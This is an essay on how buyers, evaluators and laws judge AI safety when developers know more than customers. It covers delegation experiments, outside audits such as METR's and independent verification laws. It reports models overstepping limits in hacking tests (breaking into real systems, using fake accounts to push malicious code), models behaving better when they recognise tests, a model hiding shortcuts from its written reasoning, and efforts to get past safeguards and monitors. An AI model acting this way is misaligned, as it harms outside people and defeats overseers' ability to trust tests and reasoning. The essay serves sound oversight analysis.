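People who cannot test an AI system themselves may have to rely on a published score, but a system that scores well on a public test may not do as well on their work. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in an online experiment. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins.

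Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected participants working alone to be right about 55% of the time. They varied two things:

- **The number of lemons.** Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.
- **The information.** With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons.

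This made six conditions with 50 participants each. In a seventh condition, another 30 participants faced nine lemons but had full disclosure. They also saw a data quality score, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

In the condition with six lemons, the score is partly informative. Four good systems and two lemons have high scores, so a system with a high score has a 4/6 (67%) chance of being good.

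| Choice with six lemons | Chance the system is good | Chance of a correct answer | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without AI | | 55% | 16.5 |
| Delegate to a random system | 40% | 45% | 13.5 |
| Delegate to a system with a high score | 67% | 65% | 19.5 |

A participant of average skill should not delegate when there are no scores, but should always delegate to a system with a high score, even though a third of the high-scoring systems are lemons.

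Partial disclosure raised participants' earnings by 36.4 coins per ten decisions when three systems were lemons, or about 1.2 extra correct answers. With six lemons, the gain was 23.8 coins, or 0.8 correct answers. With nine, it was 8 coins, which could have been due to chance. Participants did not delegate significantly more or less often than they did without disclosure, so the gains came from choosing better systems.

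Full disclosure helped much more, adding 91.4 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. Even so, participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, when they could have delegated all of them to a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected. Erlei and colleagues suggested that people may overrate their own judgment, like to stay in control, or distrust AI whatever its scores, but the experiment did not separate these explanations.

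The AI systems in the experiment were an experience good, because participants learned after each choice whether the answer was correct. This feedback was strong evidence compared with what buyers of security get. A correct answer was six times as likely from a good system as from a lemon, whereas at the breach rates used earlier, a year without a breach is only 1.09 times as likely with a good security product as with a lemon. The selection of systems changed every round, so participants could not stay with a good one, but they could have learned how common lemons were. They learned little about this, overestimating the number of lemons when there were three and underestimating it when there were six or nine. Buyers of a credence good, who get much less feedback, would probably do worse.

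The researchers also fixed the price and the number of lemons, so the experiment shows how buyers respond to disclosure, but not whether disclosure would lead developers to build better systems.

### When few users understand a truthful certificate

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two developers who each choose between a standard AI model and a more reliable one that is slower, costs more to run and requires a fixed investment. A truthful certificate can prove that the better model is more reliable, but only some users understand it. The others notice only the price and the delay, although they would also benefit from the reliability.

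In a simplified version, developers can't pay to make the certificate clearer. The better model's reliability is worth 2 to each user, but each user loses 0.1 from its slowness, and serving each user costs the developer 0.3 more. Each user also has a favorite developer, perhaps because they are used to its interface, and the strength of that preference is 1. If both developers offer the standard model, each serves half the users and earns 0.5.

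If one developer switches to the better model and a share *s* of users understand the certificate, the average user sees an advantage of 2*s* − 0.1. The developer then earns (2.6 + 2*s*)²/18 before paying the fixed investment.

| Share of users who understand | Price of the better model | Its market share | Profit before the fixed investment | Most the developer would invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
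| 20% | 1.3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 70% | 0.98 | 0.48 |

When 20% of users understand, the developer can raise its price only enough to cover the higher running cost, so it will not invest. When 80% understand, the better model is profitable if its fixed cost is below 0.48.

Society would gain from the better model even in the first case. Half the users would get the model, each with a net benefit of 2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.6, so it would be worth building at any fixed cost below 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. The trap shrinks but remains when more users understand. At 80%, the better model would be worth building at any fixed cost below 1.08, but no developer will pay more than 0.48.

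In this model, liability can replace users' understanding. If only 20% of users understand, but the law makes the standard model's developer expect to pay 1.2 more per user for the harm the model causes, the developer has the same incentive to switch as when 80% of users understand and there is no liability. Liability does not require users to understand anything, but a court has to connect the harm to the model.

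The model's assumption that the certificate is true is generous, since TRUSTe's record gives some reason to doubt it. But the model also leaves out experts who could read the evidence and summarize it for everyone else. Some claims are easier to summarize than others. Anyone can understand that one AI model guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer and another on 59%, but the evidence about catastrophic behavior is much harder to digest. Anthropic's latest assessment is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the assessment's conclusions depend on judgments that no single score captures.

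### Attackers who adapt to the safeguards

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by running programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers. A developer can report what percentage of known attacks these safeguards stop, but an attacker needs only one method that works, and can then share it with others.

Suppose the easiest remaining way around the safeguards takes 1,000 hours to find on average. A team that tests for 200 hours has an 82% chance of finding nothing. If 500 attackers then spend ten hours each, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The developer could therefore truthfully report that its tests found no way around the safeguards, and attackers could still get past them soon afterwards.

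Knowing how much effort the testers spent is more useful. If they had searched for 3,000 hours without success, the safeguards would probably take more than 1,000 hours to break, because the testers would have only a 5% chance of missing a weakness that takes 1,000 hours to find on average. Like an unclaimed bounty, this evidence goes out of date, for instance when attackers get better tools or learn a technique that the testers did not try.

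Safeguards can also fail because they do not cover everything. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. An average can hide such a gap. If a classifier stops 99% of the dangerous requests it screens but screens only 95% of traffic, it stops about 94% overall, which still sounds good, but an attacker who finds the unscreened route will succeed every time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) sensibly treats coverage and resistance to attack as separate subjects.

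Unlike the maker of a burglar alarm, a developer that runs its model on its own computers can look for attacks in the requests it receives and repair a weakness for every customer at once. It loses this advantage if it lets people download the model and run it themselves.

### Behavior the developer may never have seen

Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model could behave well almost all the time and still do great harm in an unusual situation, such as one where it could disable the software that monitors it.

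Developers learn little about rare, disastrous behavior from ordinary testing. If a model does something disastrous in one task in a million, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of finding nothing, but it would happen about ten times in 10 million real tasks. A developer would need about 3 million clean tests to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, and the tests would have to resemble the situations that trigger the behavior.

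A developer can also overlook bad behavior in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when it was collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator and noticed a set its search had missed.

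Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is fairly reassuring about the behavior it was looking for, although the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter had selected. If Claude tended to excuse a certain kind of behavior, the search could have missed it.

Behavior that is rare overall can be common in particular conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push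 Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Nine such runs among 481 million would be about one in 53 million, which sounds negligible. A low average rate is therefore little reassurance unless the testers have thought of the conditions that matter.

### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic tries to address this uncertainty by combining several kinds of evidence. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models probably do not have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior. It also argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. This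 is slightly worse than the year before, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

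A model may be judged low risk because it lacks the ability to do serious damage, because it has good aims, or because its developer could stop it. These are quite different claims, and the first gets weaker as models become more capable. A customer who reads only the verdict of low risk won't learn which claim it rests on.

The doubt about detection also makes a verdict of low risk less informative. Such a verdict adds little confidence if the method would often produce it even when the risk was high, just as a certificate adds little if many insecure products also hold it.

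Anthropic knew some things about its monitoring that its customers did not, as in an ordinary lemons market. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Disclosure could correct this part of customers' ignorance.

In other cases, the developer seems to be uncertain too. METR later had much more access to data when it studied a different question, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk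 Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing safety claims is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Cotra also notes that when a model does well on a benchmark for good behavior, it is hard to tell whether training improved its behavior or taught it to game the benchmark. This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is aligned, but it applies less to narrower claims, such as those about whether a developer monitors its models' work and how many planted examples of bad behavior the monitoring catches.

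### Models that recognize tests

An AI model, unlike a firewall, may be able to detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it detects a test, its test record will make it look safer than it is. Some website owners knowingly deceived security scanners by showing them a harmless page, but an AI developer may sincerely present a good test record without knowing that the model detected the tests.

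*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge if a transcript came from a test or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

Recognizing a test also seems to affect how a model behaves. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive or secretly disobey its users (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025), and the share of test runs with such behavior fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

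XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's scenario. Better training could explain the improvement, as could greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Tests can lose most of their value even if a misaligned model recognizes only some of them as tests. Suppose a safe model always passes, while a misaligned one misbehaves in 20% of the tests it does not recognize and in none of those it does. The table shows how much evidence of safety 40 passes in 40 tests would provide.

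| Share of tests the misaligned model recognizes | Chance that it passes all 40 | Evidence that a model with a clean record is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 7,500 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 68 to 1 |
| 90% | 45% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 95% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

Running more tests helps if the model fails to recognize some of them as tests. If it recognizes 90% of them, it would take about 150 clean tests to provide 20-to-1 evidence. No number is enough if it recognizes every test. Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real work, and can check records of use for behavior that the tests did not show. Both are harder for outsiders, who usually do not have the records.

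### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers another way to find out whether a model has recognized a test or is planning to cheat. But training can make the written reasoning less informative.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement, although part of the drop came from the model no longer mentioning them.

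The result makes sense if a model learns the easiest way to avoid the penalty, which can be to take a shortcut and leave it out of its reasoning rather than do the task properly. In Spence's terms, honest-looking reasoning stopped being a good signal because the penalty made it easy to produce whether or not the model cheated.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 30 of 100 tasks. If it mentions 27 of those shortcuts, 73 tasks look clean, and 3 of them (about 4%) involved an unmentioned shortcut. If it mentions only 12, 88 tasks look clean, but 18 of them (about 20%) involved one. The second record looks better, even though a clean-looking task in it is weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut.

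Google gave the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Other developers could usefully make the same promise, but a customer can't tell from a finished model whether its developer kept it. An evaluator would need to examine how the developer trained the model. Even a sincere promise would not be enough, because Google made the mistake by accident.

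### Where the comparison with security products fails

Akerlof's market has many anonymous sellers, while only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial assessment of four: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Customers know these companies by name and need not treat their products as interchangeable, so they can reward one company for a better record or punish it for a scandal. An evaluator can also hope to examine all of them, which would be impossible with thousands of software vendors.

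When buyers cannot tell products apart, having few sellers does not solve the incentive problem. In the running example, a seller who spent $100,000 on better security recovered only $1,800, because 100 sellers shared the gain from the higher price. With four sellers, it would recover $45,000, still less than half the cost. Buyers also find it harder to refuse a bad product when there are only three alternatives.

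AI models also change quickly. In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Argon. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that the announcement largely invalidated his analysis of Argon's safety documents. Anthropic's assessment applied to mid-July, and METR's review of the misalignment evidence appeared more than three months later, on October 20.

Schneier complained of the same problem with security products, but a new version of a firewall usually does the same job as the old one. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, so a judgment that rests mainly on the older model's limited abilities, as METR's did, may no longer hold.

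The largest difference is who suffers the harm. A company that buys a poor firewall bears much of the loss itself. The people and organizations that Claude affected in the AISI test, and those whose systems it entered in the other incidents, could be harmed without being Anthropic's customers, so better information for buyers would not have protected them.

Accurate information about a model's safety can make misuse worse. If a label truthfully showed that a model was easy to misuse, careful customers would avoid it, but attackers would also learn which model to choose. The remaining buyers might then include more of the people the safeguards were meant to stop.

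Some of the harm may also come before a developer has sold anything. METR studied the risk from AI agents that the four companies use internally, where a misaligned model might have access to the developer's code and computers. Even if a company never released such a model, it could still expose other people to the risk. Labels, warranties and informed customers can influence a developer through its sales, so they have little effect on how it handles a model that it uses only internally.

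## Judging outside evaluations and certificates of AI safety

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access, and California passed a law on private organizations that verify AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies are signing agreements with evaluators before anyone has worked out how such checks should operate.

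A favorable finding about an AI developer, like any certificate, is informative only if an unsafe developer would be less likely to get it than a safe one. Nobody knows how often evaluators would pass an unsafe developer, but the answers to five questions help to estimate it.

| Question | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the evaluator? | Someone other than the developer | The developer, which can replace a strict evaluator |
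| What can the evaluator see? | Internal records, staff and unreleased models | Only what the developer selects |
| Can the evaluator publish a bad result? | Yes, and it can say what the developer removed | Only if the developer agrees |
| What follows from a bad result? | The developer has to fix the problem or stop | Nothing |
| When does the finding expire? | When the system changes, or on a stated date | The finding has no date or version attached |

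### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

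An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, but METR seems to have less reason than most. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models. METR's *Updates* reports that the organization raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

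But METR also needs access from AI developers. It acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw both, and donors could replace the tokens but not the access.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. Kalkar and colleagues describe the same problem across the field, where evaluators and developers' staff often know each other and share beliefs about which risks matter.

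These ties could bias METR in either direction. Its staff may hesitate to embarrass their friends, but an organization that exists to study dangerous AI has little reason to play down the danger. METR has criticized Anthropic in public several times, which makes the ties less worrying for a customer.

A more ordinary concern about Accenture is that a consulting firm may hope to sell other services to a company it evaluates. American law bars accounting firms from selling certain services to companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the developers they examine.

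Hiring four evaluators, as OpenAI did, helps only if their work overlaps. Suppose each would notice a serious problem half the time. If all four examine the same area independently, at least one will notice it 94% of the time. If each examines a different area, the chance stays at 50%. A customer can't tell which case applies without knowing what each evaluator agreed to examine.

### What the evaluator can see

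EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Success would solve Akerlof's problem, in which the seller knows more than the buyer, but not Grigg's, in which neither knows enough. Anthropic and METR may both still not know whether a model would behave well in a rare emergency.

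Access to private documents has already changed what the public can learn. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and only someone who had read both could point this out.

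Access is of limited use without enough staff to use it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working on its assessment for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. Six full-time evaluators could do as much work in about five weeks, so the new arrangement should allow METR to examine considerably more if it keeps all six there.

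Some of METR's most useful work is attacking developers' safeguards. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported that it had also found new weaknesses in a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Reading a description of the monitoring would probably not have revealed these weaknesses.

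OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception and hacking, among other things. These tests cover only the model, so they help show what it can do, but not whether the developer would notice if it misbehaved during internal use. METR's trial assessment of four companies went further, because each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

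A developer can also influence a verdict by withholding evidence. Suppose a standard has 20 requirements and the developer provides no evidence on the four it would fail. The evaluator could then report that the developer met all 16 requirements it assessed. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators list the evidence they need before they begin, and later report what they could not assess as well as what passed and failed. Customers should treat an unassessed requirement as a failure unless the developer gives a good reason for the missing evidence, because otherwise developers benefit from withholding it.

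Sometimes the organization being evaluated doesn't have the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe an audit of Michigan's unemployment agency, which used an automated system from an outside supplier. The agency could not give the state's auditor complete and timely answers because it depended on the supplier to produce the data. An evaluator examining a hospital's or bank's use of AI may therefore need a right to information from the developer too.

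### Whether the public learns of a bad result

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic has used this right to very different extents. In March 2026, METR reviewed five redactions connected with an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models, and judged that publishing the missing passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. In November, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

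That reason is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had removed evidence, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under these terms, a developer can't turn a bad verdict into a good one. But readers can't check the reasoning behind the verdict, so the evaluation is itself a credence good, and they have to judge METR by its competence and record.

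METR has issued at least one clearly unfavorable verdict. In May 2026, it found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an account of the differences. Publishing only the updated review would have hidden how much Anthropic had needed to change.

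OpenAI's evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Suppose a model is the company's best for six months, and an evaluator needs two months to examine it. A report published immediately could inform customers for the remaining four months, but a three-month delay would leave only one. Some delay is reasonable if the report describes a weakness that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it, but a fixed limit would stop the company from delaying a report until it is no longer useful.

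### What follows from a bad result

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. This seems right, because a bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that customers, staff or governments respond. That can still be worthwhile, as the expected revision of the February report suggests, but customers should not treat a company with an embedded evaluator as if the evaluator were a regulator.

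A law could give findings more force, depending on which findings trigger government action. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. In its October review of Anthropic, METR judged the risk low but the evidence inadequate, which would not have met that test. If a finding of inadequate evidence has no legal consequence, a developer has little reason to produce better evidence, because it might reveal a danger that poor evidence would miss.

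### How soon a finding expires

Kalkar and colleagues recommend that each finding apply only to a specified version and use, and that evaluators reassess the system when the developer updates it. A model that drafts emails safely may not be safe for screening job applicants. A review may also appear after the developer has moved on to a newer version. METR, for example, published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before its October review of Anthropic's earlier July models appeared.

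This rule is sound but could be expensive. If a full evaluation costs $1 million and a developer makes a significant change every month, the developer would need $12 million a year for each product. Evaluators could save money by separating findings about a model from findings about the company. A model's test results may be out of date within weeks, while a judgment about whether the company investigates incidents properly might hold for a year.

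### Licensing private verifiers

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government authorizes to certify AI developers or systems. In the usual proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses IVOs to check for them. Developers choose which IVO to use, and a certificate satisfies a legal duty or brings some other benefit.

The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea of private AI verifiers to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for competing private regulators and Dean Ball's for private governance. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Supporters argue that government agencies understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules cannot keep up with it. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology and competition would push them to improve their methods.

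In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) use Akerlof's argument to make a related case for independent certification. They point out that investors have as much trouble as customers recognizing developers that take safety seriously. They cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

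Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that publishing more information may not help, because a company that documents its product's weaknesses also helps plaintiffs and competitors, while one that says little avoids this. Honesty therefore burdens the careful developer more, when a good signal should burden it less. An outside certifier could examine the weaknesses in confidence and publish only a grade.

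They propose several grades, each requiring stronger evidence than the last, and expect large customers to make certification common. SOC 2 reports became almost compulsory this way, without any law. The allegations about Delve make that precedent less encouraging, because they suggest that customers can create demand for a certificate without creating demand for strict standards.

### What the laws require so far

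American lawmakers have adopted parts of the IVO idea, mostly without requiring developers to do anything. The table shows where things stood in October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

| Law or bill | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | The state may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot |
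| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Organizations can apply for official IVO status |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors have to register with the state by 2029 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Organizations could apply for a voluntary IVO license |
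| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Licensed IVOs would assess very large developers every six months |

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organization's standards. The enacted law lets organizations become independent verification organizations (IVOs) but does not require developers to use one. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both Californian laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that they would add to a patchwork of conflicting standards. OpenAI's support is little evidence of how safe its models are, because a law that requires nothing of developers burdens an unsafe developer no more than a safe one.

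Connecticut's pilot gives developers a modest reason to take part, because they can use a certificate as evidence in a civil case, though it doesn't fully protect them. Suppose a developer faces a $20 million claim and has a 50% chance of losing. A certificate that cuts that chance to 40% is worth $2 million to the developer. Full protection would be worth $10 million, but the victim would have no chance to show that the IVO had been careless. Connecticut's approach is better because a court can still ask what the certificate was based on.

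The Illinois law is stricter, requiring auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer. They will examine how the developer assesses catastrophic risks. These audits could establish whether a developer followed its own procedures, but customers will still need to know whether those procedures were any good.

Self-assessment is still the norm in many countries outside the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluating AI, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for evaluation by an independent third party. Some provisions offer both. Draft laws in Nigeria and Kenya would have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

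### If developers hire their own referees

The AI Frontiers essay objects that under most IVO proposals, developers would select and pay the organizations that certify them. Competition might then reward the most lenient IVO rather than the most accurate. Kalkar and colleagues point to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that could not get a top rating from one credit rating agency went to another, and risky mortgage securities ended up with top ratings.

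Suppose an IVO earns a profit of $2 million a year from a large developer and would lose that client for five years if it refused a certificate. Refusing would cost it $10 million. If it certifies an unsafe developer, there may be only a 5% chance that an accident exposes the mistake and costs the IVO its license, worth $40 million. The expected penalty is $2 million, so the IVO expects to lose less money by granting the certificate than by refusing it.

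Two measures could change this calculation. If an overseer re-examined a third of all certificates and recognized every bad one, the expected penalty would rise to at least $13 million, more than the IVO would lose by refusing. Alternatively, developers could pay into a common fund whose administrator assigns the IVOs, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, so that a strict IVO would not lose the client. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat used both measures, and the auditors' reports became much more honest.

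Assignment would be harder for frontier AI, because few organizations are qualified to evaluate it. If only three are qualified and two have recently worked for the developer, the administrator has no real choice. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of the fund on training and on grants for new evaluators. They also propose testing evaluators' skill, sometimes without telling the evaluators which cases are tests. For example, an overseer could train a model to misbehave in a hidden way and see which IVOs notice. The results would show how often each IVO passes an unsafe model, which is what a customer most needs to know.

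The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. If the accident in the example would cost an insurer $1 billion, a 5% chance of it would be an expected loss of $50 million, giving the insurer a much stronger reason than the IVO to examine the developer carefully. LawAI, the institute's own site, adds that an insurer with many clients benefits from precautions that protect them all, as one fire-resistant house protects its neighbors. However, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that cyber insurers never developed the means to verify their customers' security, so AI insurers might also need good outside evaluators.

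### How thoroughly an auditor looked

Two certificates with the same verdict can rest on very different amounts of work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a way to show the difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) defines an audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information.

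The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest involves continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A level describes how much confidence an audit can justify, not whether the result is good. A developer could receive a bad verdict at a high level, and customers could rely on that verdict more than on a good one at the lowest level.

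This distinction is useful because graded labels such as Singapore's blur it. Developers may still be tempted to advertise a high level as if it were a high safety score. The auditor could prevent this by requiring developers to always publish the level with the verdict.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. A certificate means that an auditor found the organization has a working system for setting policies, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, checking its own performance and correcting problems. It does not mean that any particular AI model is safe.

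Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants. One decides it can tolerate wrongly rejecting 2% of qualified people, and the other 15%. If both justify the decision, record their results and follow their own procedures, both could be certified. The certificate would help a customer avoid a company that never measured its errors, but it wouldn't help them choose between these two.

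Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten standards, laws and other schemes for AI. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 as strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's whole life, but found that it required no evidence of real-world impact and gave the market no useful signal. These ratings are their own judgments, based on published documents. They also want certificates to show that AI systems do some good. Such certificates could mislead customers who care mainly about safety if a system's benefits could offset its risks. The proposal tries to avoid this with a minimum standard for risk.

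Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It should keep out some incompetent certifiers, but the company seeking a certificate still usually chooses and pays its certifier. A customer should check that the certificate covers the part of the company that builds the product. The customer should also ask for the list of controls the company adopted, its reasons for leaving any out, and the problems the auditor found.

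### Safety frameworks as signals

Developers also try to earn trust by their own actions. Such an action is a good signal by Spence's test only if it would burden an unsafe developer more than a safe one.

Many developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will use if they find any. By February 2025, METR had listed such policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A careless developer can write a framework about as easily as a careful one, so having one is weak evidence that a developer is careful. With so many companies publishing one, the outcome looks like pooling.

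Following a framework could cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose a framework requires a three-month delay that costs $500 million whenever a model's safeguards fail a test. If a careful developer's safeguards fail 10% of the time and a careless one's fail 60% of the time, their expected costs are $50 million and $300 million. But if developers design their own tests and announce the results themselves, a careless one can make its test easy and avoid the cost.

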